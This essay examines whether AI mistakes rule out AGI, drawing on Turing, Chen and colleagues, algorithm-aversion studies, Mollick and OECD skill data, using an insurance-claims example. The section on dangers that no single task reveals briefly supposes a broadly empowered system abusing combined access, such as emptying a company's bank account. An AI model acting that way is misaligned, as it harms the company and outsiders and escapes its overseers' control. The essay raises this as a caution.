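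One of the two ways around the second step is to let the system keep notes. In the ARC games, Astra invented a shorthand for what it had learned and used it to plan later moves, so it can clearly learn *within* a task. If it kept its notes from one job to the next, it would differ less from Dana, because many competent people rely on a notebook. The test would then be whether the system finds the right note and applies it to "leek" as well as to "brust".

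The other way to correct a mistake is to retrain the model. Chollet argued in 2024 that developers do fix a mistake once it becomes well known, but that a slightly different prompt can bring the same kind of mistake back. If so, developers are fixing individual cases without teaching the model to avoid that kind of mistake. But a correction that does work reaches every copy of the model at once, whereas correcting Dana doesn't correct her eleven colleagues.

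### What would change their minds

Hassabis's test for AGI is to give a team of experts a couple of months with the system and see whether they find an obvious flaw. He has since proposed a much harder test, which Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. This fits his idea of AGI as the human brain at its best. It would not suit a definition that only requires a system to match the average adult, since the average adult would fail the test.

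ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs its tests to measure the remaining gap. By that logic, it should accept that AI is AGI once it can no longer devise tasks that people pick up quickly and AI does not. Mitchell's complaints suggest looking instead for scores that hold up when researchers reword the questions and add distractions, and that predict how the system performs outside the test. Anyone could easily test learning by correcting a deployed system once and giving it a variant of the same problem a month later.

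Marcus's position is harder to classify because he has put his name to both a list of tasks that would count as strong evidence of generality and an essay that warns against treating behavior as decisive. These are compatible if strong evidence can be less than decisive, but his position would be awkward if a system passed the tasks on his list.

A commenter on Daily Nous asked Maudlin whether he would ever call a system intelligent based on its performance alone. "Just on the basis of the output? No, of course not," he replied. He would need to know how the system arrived at its answers. So Maudlin would not call Generalist intelligent just because it processed a billion insurance claims without an error.

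## The view that mistakes do not disqualify AI, because people make them too

The reply that people make mistakes too is older than AI research. Alan Turing gave a version of it on February 20, 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society about a computer he was designing. He was answering an argument that no machine could be intelligent. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a mathematician who gets stuck can look for new methods of proof, and so ought to be able to settle any given formula eventually.

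Turing argued that "fair play must be given to the machine". He said its designers could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people readily overlook this and give them another chance, but he thought "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

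The theorems behind Turing's sentence rule out a machine that always answers and is always right. They allow one that is always right but sometimes doesn't answer, so a chatbot could admit ignorance more often without contradicting them. The sentence therefore doesn't excuse every error an AI makes, though it can seem to out of context. Turing added that we can't infer from the theorems how much intelligence a fallible machine might show.

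He also wanted machines to be judged fairly on training and originality. Mathematicians train for years before anyone expects results from them, and hardly anyone adds much to human knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect more of a machine. By that standard, Hassabis's Einstein Test is a test of genius, and nearly everyone with general intelligence would fail it.

A year later, in his report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described a mistake that a clever child is more likely to make. A teacher asks the young Gauss, the future mathematician, to add 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54. He writes down 483 at once, because he notices that the numbers rise in equal steps and knows a shortcut. After several such sums, the teacher sets one that begins 23 + 34 + 45 and rises by 11 each time, except that the ninth number is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might miss this, use the shortcut and get the sum wrong.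 Less intelligent children, who add the numbers one by one, probably wouldn't.

The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks failing at something easy shows a lack of intelligence, but it works because we can see where the error came from. ClaimReader's mistake with the "brust" letter might be similarly excusable if, say, misspelled claims in its training data were more often fraudulent. Someone would have to investigate the cause to find out, because counting ClaimReader's errors wouldn't show whether this one was excusable.

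In the paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing (1950) also answered the opposite complaint, that machines *couldn't* make mistakes and that their perfect arithmetic would give them away in conversation. He attributed this complaint to a confusion between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine do something its designers didn't intend. A machine makes an error of conclusion when it runs as designed but produces a false statement. Turing expected errors of conclusion from any machine that draws general conclusions from examples, which is how language models learn.

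The "brust" letter is an error of conclusion, since nothing in the hardware broke. A clerk's misjudgment is the same broad kind of error, though this kind also includes some very stupid errors. Turing's example was a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly.

### The argument in Nature

The fullest recent defense of this view is by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer their own question with yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

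1. People are the clearest example of general intelligence, so it can't require anything that people lack.
2. No person is perfect, masters every subject or performs at a superhuman level. General intelligence therefore requires none of these.
3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads.
4. The same behavior should count as the same evidence when a machine produces it.
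5. Large language models now supply this evidence, and more of it than we ask of any individual person.
6. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models do too.

They describe three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last, rather than a single decisive test. Johnson sets out the tiers in an article for the university.

| Tier | What it asks for | Met, according to Chen and colleagues? |
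|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed |

For the lowest tier, they could cite a Turing test run at their own university in March 2025. Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The argument doesn't depend on the highest tier, since few people would reach it.

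The tiers have held up better than some of the objections to them. In February, a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a Leiter Reports discussion among philosophers and other academics, saw no evidence that language models could produce original proofs and no reason to expect any. Seven months later, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the sort of result the superhuman tier describes.

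The usual complaint is that language models "hallucinate", meaning they state invented things as fact. Chen and colleagues give mistakes only a few lines. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they answer that hallucination is becoming less common and wouldn't disqualify a model anyway, because people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, "often asserting them confidently".

### Whether these particular mistakes are compatible with intelligence

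People's mistakes show that a generally intelligent being can make mistakes, but not that it could make the ones AI makes, or as many. Fluent speakers of French sometimes get a noun's gender wrong. But French has only two genders, so someone who gets half of them wrong is doing no better than guessing, and it would be odd to defend that person's French by pointing out that fluent speakers make mistakes too.

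Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the word "hallucination" hides this gap. A person who hallucinates has a disturbed perception of the world, but a language model, as she describes it, just picks the wrong statistical correlate, so it can make mistakes completely unlike a person's. In an example discussed on Leiter Reports, the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. They drew the possum well but labeled it worse than a small child could, placing the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot.

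The best reply is that people make strange mistakes too, and we explain those mistakes one at a time. David Duffy, answering Freschi, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder in which people may fill the gaps with invented memories. He doesn't think such deficits deprive anyone of general intelligence. The possum labels may have a specific explanation too. Another commenter suggested that developers had trained the parts that handle images separately and attached them to the language model afterward, which would make the labels a sign of poor integration.

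AI sometimes makes mistakes because it lacks information. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, reported on his blog that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He blames their training on judicial opinions, which cite the law but leave out other considerations that swayed the judges, such as their views on economic policy. When a commenter asked whether this was ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, Leiter answered that it made the models less intelligent than people who understand what courts are doing. I think the commenter has the stronger argument, if only because law students make the same mistake.

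*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more general case against reading too much into failures. It criticizes researchers who concluded that models have no theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe) because the models failed altered versions of the standard tests. Those failures don't show that the ability is absent, because such abilities come in degrees, and people differ in how much of them they have. This supports Chen and colleagues against anyone who says that a failure proves an ability absent. It also makes their plain "yes" look too simple, because it leaves open how much of an ability a model has.

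### Objections to the definition

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that such a system would need a body, Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, meaning that it favors human traits for no good reason. They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

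Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds this "puzzling", because the definition is about what humans can do. If controlling a body is a core human cognitive ability, the alien on the radio may be intelligent but lacks general intelligence under that definition. Will Conner adds that Hawking is a poor example, since he had a body.

A decent answer to Story is that a definition can take its list of tasks from people without requiring a machine to do them in a human way. Chess ratings were designed for human players, but people accept them for programs that can't physically move the pieces. The definition also covers only "almost all" cognitive tasks, which leaves room to exclude motor control. But the same wording would have to excuse other gaps too, and with too many exceptions "almost all" becomes "most". Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form goals of their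 own, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when asked. Yet people spend all day deciding what is worth doing, and that certainly seems cognitive.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) objects to the word "cognitive". If cognitive tasks are those that require intelligence, defining intelligence by them is circular. Chen and colleagues avoid this circularity by listing examples, including mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning. Feser also objects that the definition can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, a worry he shares with Maudlin and with Quattrociocchi and colleagues.

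Feser believes that programs can be tripped up because they don't understand the words they use. He thinks fixing their mistakes would only produce "a more convincing simulation", so his objection doesn't depend on the mistakes.

One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that the comparison is unfair to *people*. Chen and colleagues excuse a model for not matching the best number theorists and the best physicists at once, since no person could, but no person has a model's memory, data or electricity supply either. The commenter compared this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, measuring it against a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. Chen and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that someone who needed ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who needed one. That is right if general intelligence is about what a system can do. If it is about how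 efficiently a system learns, as ARC Prize holds, then the model's extra resources matter a great deal.

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus objects instead that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same. He says people adopted the term "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI, and that it brings to mind superintelligence or the robots of *Star Wars*. A reader who accepts that language models have general intelligence may therefore end up believing a much stronger claim.

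Chen and colleagues can reply that they explicitly separate general intelligence from superintelligence, and that earlier use of the term supports them, since Goertzel's book didn't require an AGI to outperform anyone. Magnus is still right about how people understand the term today. He also thinks that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", and that the answer to the title question is therefore partly yes and partly no. That seems a fair description of GPT-5's scores on the ten abilities Hendrycks and colleagues measured.

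### Whether people show machines less mercy

Turing's remark about mercy was a guess about psychology that psychologists have since tested. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' files and predicted how each applicant had later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

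One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model forecast better than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business school task, and 90% to 97% larger in another task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. Across the studies, the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% of whom saw the model do better, were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing human forecasts go wrong didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on a human.

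Vanity can't fully explain the effect, which also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger. The evidence is weaker for people who had seen the model outperform the human, because the drop among them was statistically significant in only three of the four experiments that could test for it.

It was also sensible for participants to lose some confidence in the model, since the researchers had introduced it as sophisticated and it then missed by an average of about 23 percentiles. But participants who saw both sets of forecasts could see that the human ones missed by about 27. They were paid only for accuracy, so the model's mistakes gave them no reason to choose a forecaster that made bigger ones, and doing so anyway was a clear double standard.

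Later work suggests that people have no general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed, noting for example that people trusted friends over software to recommend books, films and jokes. The preference for algorithms fits fairly well with the 2015 studies, in which participants who hadn't yet seen the model's results had more confidence in it than in human forecasts, and the aversion set in once they saw it err.

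Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

All of these experiments were about whose judgment to rely on, and nobody asked the participants whether the model was intelligent. The results make Turing's suspicion plausible, but they can't show that any particular critic of AI is biased. An argument like Mitchell's about the kiwis would also be just as strong if she disliked computers.

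### When a higher standard is fair

People can have good reasons to demand more of a machine. One way to test a reason is to ask whether they would demand the same of a person in the machine's position. Suppose the insurance company tolerates an error rate of 6% from its clerks but drops ClaimReader at 4%. If the only reason anyone can give is that ClaimReader is a machine, the company is behaving like Dietvorst's participants and will decide more claims wrongly as a result. The higher standard is fair if the reason is that ClaimReader would decide every claim in the country, because the company would also watch Dana more closely if it gave her that much power.

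Another reason, from a commenter on Daily Nous, is that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her answers are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are "completely unpredictable". The commenter offers no measurements, and "completely" is surely too strong. But an employer would also worry about a clerk who couldn't tell when he was guessing.

These are reasons to be cautious about what to entrust to a system, but they don't show that it lacks intelligence. Airlines expect far more of a pilot than anyone expects of a cyclist, yet nobody concludes that cyclists lack general intelligence. Chen and colleagues draw a similar distinction. According to Johnson, they think industry leaders distort the question by demanding perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person.

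Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the same distinction in their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than today's machines, but people still recognize it as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

The comparison with ENIAC is apt. "It made a mistake, so it isn't AGI" is a bad inference, because it assumes that nothing with general intelligence makes mistakes, and Dana makes them every week. But the comparison also shows why the argument is of little use to the manager at the insurance company, since nobody would run a modern insurer on ENIAC. To defend ClaimReader, the manager needs the count of 40 errors against the clerks' 60, because "people make mistakes too" would have been just as true if ClaimReader had got 400 claims wrong.

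## The view that AI should be compared with the person who would otherwise do the task

The manager who defended ClaimReader has a practical argument that doesn't depend on what intelligence is. Somebody or something has to decide those 1,000 claims. If ClaimReader doesn't, the clerks will, and they will get about 60 wrong instead of about 40. A company that rejects ClaimReader for not being AGI makes 20 more mistakes and gains nothing. In steps, this argument from alternatives runs:

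1. Deciding whether to use an AI system means choosing between the system and whatever would happen without it.
2. That choice should depend on how the outcomes differ, for example in errors, cost and delay.
3. Once the company knows those differences, finding out whether the system is AGI doesn't change them.
4. So the label should not affect the choice.

The word "once" is necessary in the third step because a company that knew nothing else about a system would find it useful to hear that the system was AGI by a demanding definition. An employer reading a job application finds a degree useful in the same way, but has little use for it after watching the person work for a year.

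### Nilsson, Altman and Mollick

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted a better way to recognize human-level AI. In 2005 he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. Machines pass by doing the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". His sample of jobs included computer programmer, paralegal, roofer's helper, tour guide and marriage counselor. He expected colleagues to object that AI would never manage all of them, and replied that "humans do all of those things."

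In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests giving machines a vocational exam for each job, and doubts that any one person could pass a long list of them. It also notes that Nilsson softened his test to count the jobs that machines *could* do, whether or not employers had automated them, because many jobs would disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each, in a passage quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). The paper contrasts such systems with IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson's technology to insurance would have taken extensive reprogramming, which the paper compares to performing brain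 surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, compared AGI with a single employee rather than a whole workforce. In New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), he called it "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". He had used the phrase in an interview with the investor Reid Hoffman, which Chartable's *AI for the Next Era* dates to August 2022. A summary of that interview, Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, adds that the system should do anything you would be happy to have a *remote* co-worker do. The remote-work condition excludes the roofer's helper and most of the other manual jobs on Nilsson's list.

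It isn't clear which median Altman meant. Miessler, in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, took him to mean a person of median IQ, and objected that a solid programmer or attorney needs more than that. But employers choose attorneys from among qualified people, so "that you could hire" may already limit the comparison to them. Miessler thought the important point was that you could train such a hire to do anything. Altman has since called AGI a fuzzy concept and said he has several definitions of it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI*.

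*The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 post by entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick on his blog One Useful Thing, proposes a way to decide when AI is worth using. Mollick wasn't trying to define AGI. He asks whether the best AI available to you now would do a better job than "the best available human that is actually able to help in a particular situation". The bar therefore differs between users, and may change for the same user from one week to the next.

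ClaimReader gets a different result from each test. Under Nilsson's, it might add one job to the count if it could do the whole job, but it is the sort of special-purpose system he hoped to avoid. It fails Altman's because you couldn't ask it to do anything else. It passes Mollick's if nobody available does better than 4%, so it might pass on a day when only a trainee is free and fail when the best senior reviewer is available. Nilsson and Altman compared AI with workers to test whether it meets a definition. The argument from alternatives supports only Mollick's test, since employers rarely have to choose between a machine and the median human.

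### An expert, a novice or nobody

Suppose a tenant who reads no Portuguese has to sign a Portuguese lease with 40 clauses. She can get an AI translation that gets three of them wrong.

If a professional translator is free that afternoon at a price she can afford and would misread only one clause, she should hire the translator. Mollick accepts this, writing of his own field that good mentors, coders and co-founders would be better than the AI for anyone who had them.

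If her only other option is a cousin who took Portuguese for a year and would misread nine clauses, she should use the AI, even though it makes the same three mistakes as before.

If someone can't find a person to do the task, the AI should be compared with no help at all. Mollick writes that for many people "the Best Available Human is nobody". He reports that about a third of Americans had had an idea for a startup in the previous five years, but fewer than half of them had even researched it on the web. To show what help they could get from AI, he spent a timed 20 minutes with GPT-4, which suggested businesses, wrote a pitch, built a clickable website for one of them and criticized it while playing a high school teacher. He admits that he had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard for helping founders, but he thought startups were a fairly safe place to experiment because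 founders can ignore bad advice.

A poor translation can be worse than none. Suppose one of the three misread clauses makes the tenant pay for all repairs, but the AI translates it as making the landlord pay. She then signs confidently, when she might have refused to sign without a translation. Mollick was similarly cautious about education, health care and mental health. He saw the greatest need there, because so many people have no expert to turn to, but he didn't think the AI of 2023 could do any of the three well or safely.

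She could also combine the two by paying the translator to check only the clauses about money. Mollick says in *Superhuman?*, a later post, that people working with AI often do better than either alone, but that in some areas, such as diagnosing complex diseases, human judgment seems to make the AI's decisions worse. So she shouldn't assume that the combination is best.

### Why the two tests come apart

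A pocket calculator does long division better than any bookkeeper, and a route planner navigates better than most passengers with a paper map. Like ClaimReader, both can do better than the person who would otherwise do the task without being anywhere near AGI.

People have often been wrong about which tasks require general intelligence. MIRI's post says that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have thought AGI had arrived on seeing a car as capable as Google's driverless one. Google built its car partly with what the post calls "cheats", such as precisely mapping almost every road beforehand. A passenger has no reason to mind the map, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the car could drive without one. Mollick worries that people who wait for a machine that beats humans at *every* task will overlook the tasks where AI is already better. He thinks the same standard can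 also make people seem more replaceable than they are.

An AGI can also be a worse choice than the person who would otherwise do the task. Suppose Generalist, the system that scores 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, learns to decide claims as accurately as Dana but costs $12 a claim, while she costs $4. The company has no reason to switch. Speed can matter as much as price. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both book the right flight.

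The AI also has to be available to whoever needs the task done. In 2023 Mollick wrote that a child in Uganda had the same AI as Goldman Sachs, though he warned that this might not last. The internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was stronger than Astra, but an insurer that can't buy access to it can't use it to decide claims.

Even a machine that is better than Dana at everything may not be the right choice for everything. Foresight Institute explains this with David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Say that in an hour Generalist can decide 60 claims or write 20 letters to customers, while Dana can decide 6 claims or write 4 letters. Writing a letter takes Generalist as long as deciding three claims, but takes Dana only as long as deciding one and a half. So Dana should write the letters, although Generalist writes them five times as fast. This holds only while Generalist's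 time is scarce. If the company can run a second copy for less than Dana's wage, it will probably do that instead.

### A job is more than its listed tasks

In the trial, every clerk got a complete file and returned a decision. On an ordinary day, Dana also does work that her error rate doesn't measure, such as phoning a customer who forgot to attach photographs, noticing that three suspicious claims involve the same plumber, and warning a new colleague about dishwasher claims.

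Steve Newman thinks AI researchers have neglected the question of what people actually do. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, he wrote that the key question about AI had become "can it hold down a job". In a later post, *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, he complains that people predict AI will do everything humans do without having described what that is. One of his examples is a support specialist at a software company, who has to keep learning about new features and bugs, and know when to pass a problem on, to whom, and exactly what to ask for. Another is planning a child's summer, which means getting information from several busy relatives and judging which of their answers to double-check.

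Newman wrote in early 2025, and his account of what AI couldn't do is out of date. He opened with Jack Morris's joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. The point is still fair, because succeeding at one task people find extremely hard doesn't show that a system can do the rest of someone's job.

What happens to the rest of the job also matters. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, imagines a lawyer who no longer spends hours reviewing routine documents and so has more time to understand what the client wants, but other workers may be less lucky. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks were taken over by computers. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by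 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Nobody could have predicted which group would end up better paid just from knowing that computers did both groups' routine tasks better.

The reply is to compare whole jobs when the employer wants to hand over a whole job. The company could have ClaimReader run Dana's desk for a month, including the missing photographs and angry phone calls. People who write definitions of AGI agree on this point. Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the important workflows of the setting where someone will use it. They say cognitive tests can help explain why a system fails, while tests in the actual setting can inform the decision to deploy it.

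A trial at Dana's desk may still be too conservative, because it assumes the work will stay organized around a person's job. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over a person's part in it. For example, Nilsson's list of jobs includes dishwasher. A dishwashing machine would do very badly if it had to use a sponge as a person does, so the fair comparison is between the machine's way of getting plates clean and the person's.

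### When the current worker is a poor standard

An AI can do better than a bad process without being very good. The clerks get 6% of claims wrong, but they might get only 2% wrong if the company gave them a clearer form and had a second clerk read the difficult cases. If so, these changes would reduce errors more than using ClaimReader, which gets 4% wrong.

A defender of the comparison can accept this completely. The argument from alternatives requires considering what else the company could do, which includes improving the form. The mistake was to consider only two options. But a better option counts only if the company would actually carry it out. If it has talked about a new form for six years and never made one, its customers will get the 6%.

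A harder problem is that using AI today affects who could do the task later. A company that gives all its easy claims to a machine may stop hiring trainees, and in ten years it will have nobody like Dana to compare the machine with. The company could regret this result even if each year's comparison was correct.

### Who answers for a mistake

If Dana wrongly refuses a claim, the customer can ask her why, and her employer can discipline or dismiss her. She also has a reputation to protect, whereas ClaimReader has none and punishing it would be pointless. Someone might reasonably prefer a clerk who makes slightly more mistakes but can be held accountable for them.

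Customers mostly hold the company responsible for a mistake, whether a person or a machine read the file, and the company can pay compensation as easily for a machine's error as for a clerk's. But the company's responsibility doesn't replace the care people take when a mistake would be their own, so many companies would have a person approve the machine's decisions. Mollick also recommends checking, but he warns, as MIT Sloan reports, that once a model is good enough "everyone tends to fall asleep at the wheel". A clerk who approves 1,000 letters a day has probably read very few of them, so blaming her for the "brust" letter would be unfair and useless.

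Dana working alone should therefore be compared with ClaimReader and its reviewer together, counting the reviewer's wages and the errors that both ClaimReader and the reviewer miss. When someone's liberty or health is at stake, having a named person who can explain the decision may justify some extra errors. Most customers claiming for a burst pipe would probably prefer a correct decision to one that a named person can explain.

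### Dangers that no single task reveals

Suppose fifty departments of a large company each compare Generalist with their own staff, and it does the work better every time. Each department then gives it the access the job needs, so one system now reads the email, approves the payments and maintains the software. No employee had all of that access, so there was no worker in the same position to compare it with, and none of the fifty trials tested what it would do with all of that access together.

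Burnell and colleagues say that predicting how a system will behave requires looking at its propensities, or what it tends to do, as well as what it can do. These propensities include how willing it is to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values. An error rate on insurance claims contains almost no information about either.

The defender can answer that the company should compare the whole arrangement with the one it replaced, in which fifty groups of people had limited powers and could catch one another's mistakes. That is right in principle, but the worst outcomes might be rare, very large and borne mostly by outsiders, so the company would have no record to compare. The third step of the argument from alternatives is weakest here because the company doesn't know all the differences that matter, and a system's breadth is a reason to suspect that there are some the company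 can't measure.

The warning applies whether or not a system counts as AGI. A system with no long-term memory could empty the company's bank account even though it would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker who cares more about whether AI systems stay aligned with human intentions than about whether the singularity has arrived.

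## Which people AI is compared with, and how often they err

An employer can compare an AI system with the person who would otherwise do the task. Researchers usually can't, because they don't know who will use their results or whom those users could hire. They pick a reference group instead, and people who quote the results tend to call that group "the average human". The phrase can mean all adults, adults with a certain amount of schooling, average workers in the job, or even experts.

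Suppose the insurance company also gives its 1,000 claims to people outside the office. Adults picked at random get 300 wrong, and adults who finished high school get 250 wrong. The clerks get 60 wrong, as before, and a senior reviewer working alone gets 20 wrong. Generalist, with 90 errors, makes far fewer mistakes than either group of outsiders but more than the clerks or the senior reviewer. ClaimReader, with 40 errors, does better than everyone except the senior reviewer. A salesperson could truthfully call both systems better than the average human, but only ClaimReader is better than the average clerk.

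### What the average adult can read and calculate

The best evidence on all adults comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that tests adults' skills about once a decade. Its latest survey tested around 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries, according to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024). Participants averaged 260 in literacy and 263 in numeracy on scales from 0 to 500. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* divides both scales into levels.

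| Level | Adults at this level in literacy | Adults at this level in numeracy | What they can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 8.9% | 8.6% | Single sentences and very short, simple paragraphs |
| 1 | 17.1% | 16.3% | A page or so with little distracting information |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% | Longer texts with some distracting information, and simple websites |
| 3 | 30.9% | 30.6% | Dense or lengthy texts, sometimes from sources that disagree |
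| 4 | 10.6% | 12.2% | Long, dense texts about abstract and unfamiliar situations |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.7% | Probably several dense texts at once, while judging which to trust |

Both averages fall in Level 2. In numeracy, adults at this level can do a calculation with several steps and read a doughnut chart. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives sample questions. In an easy reading question, people read a short passage about bread and find the sentence that gives the moisture level at which crackers go soft. In one numeracy question, a cold store must stay between −20°C and −15°C, and people pick out the acceptable temperatures from a table. In another, they work out the size of a wall and then how many kilograms of render they need to cover it.

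Many adults find even simpler tasks hard. *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a 2026 OECD report, found that 31% of adults scored at Level 1 or below in literacy, numeracy or both. Adults at this level typically struggle to fill out basic forms or find one clearly stated fact in a short text. The share was 13% in Japan, 37% in the United States and 61% in Chile, so the skills of "the average human" also depend on the country. The survey covers few poor countries, so average skills worldwide are probably lower.

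These figures suggest why the average adult would fail most professional tasks. Deciding an insurance claim may require reading a long policy, a plumber's invoice and a customer's letter that contradicts the invoice. This resembles Level 3 reading, and more than half of adults score below Level 3 in literacy. Even a very good reader would lack the professional knowledge. The OECD designed its questions to need no specialized knowledge, so it left out texts specific to one job.

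The average adult may still be good at their job, because people specialize in a few things and rarely have to do a randomly chosen professional task. Beating the average adult at tax law is therefore weak evidence of an AI's ability, since the average adult has never studied it. But an AI that does worse than the average adult at finding a fact in a short text has a serious weakness, because almost every office job involves that skill.

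### Google DeepMind's baseline of high school graduates

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed for their ten cognitive faculties works as follows:

1. Test the AI system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, come in varied formats and range from easy to very hard for people. Researchers should keep them private, so that no system has seen the answers, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.
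2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. They get the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The result is a profile of ten percentiles.

The sample should be demographically representative of the adult population, except that everyone in it must have at least an upper secondary education (a high school diploma in the United States). Burnell and colleagues set this requirement because they want to know how systems will do in real situations, which often call for knowledge that people acquire at school and develop as adults.

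That condition raises the standard quite a lot. In the OECD's survey, adults who stopped after finishing upper secondary school scored 43 points higher in literacy than adults who hadn't finished it, a large difference given that the standard deviation for all adults is 55 points. University graduates and others with tertiary education scored another 33 points higher. Burnell and colleagues' typical person therefore reads better than the average adult, but probably worse than the "well-educated adult" in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

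Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything the tests cover.

The second and third profiles differ more than they seem to. Suppose a system scores exactly at the median on all ten faculties, so that half the sample does better on any given one. If people's ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people who didn't beat the system on any faculty would be (1/2)^10, or about one in 1,000. The real share would be larger, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it couldn't exceed half, and most people in the sample would beat the system on at least one faculty.

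Now suppose the system is at the 99th percentile on all ten. At most 1% of people beat it on any one faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten. The other 90% or more don't beat it on any. When someone reports that an AI "outperforms humans on every cognitive faculty", it matters a lot which of these profiles they mean.

Reaching the median on all ten abilities is also harder than being an average person. By the same arithmetic, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten if the abilities were unrelated. People make up for their weak areas with strong ones, or with colleagues. Requiring a machine to have no weak areas is reasonable if the claim is that it has the full range of human abilities, but an employer wouldn't hold an applicant to that standard.

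Even performing at the 99th percentile of adults doesn't amount to professional expertise. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist, so the adult at the 99th percentile for reading scans almost certainly isn't one. A sample of 1,000 also has only ten people in the top 1%, which is why Burnell and colleagues say even a result in that range would need further scrutiny.

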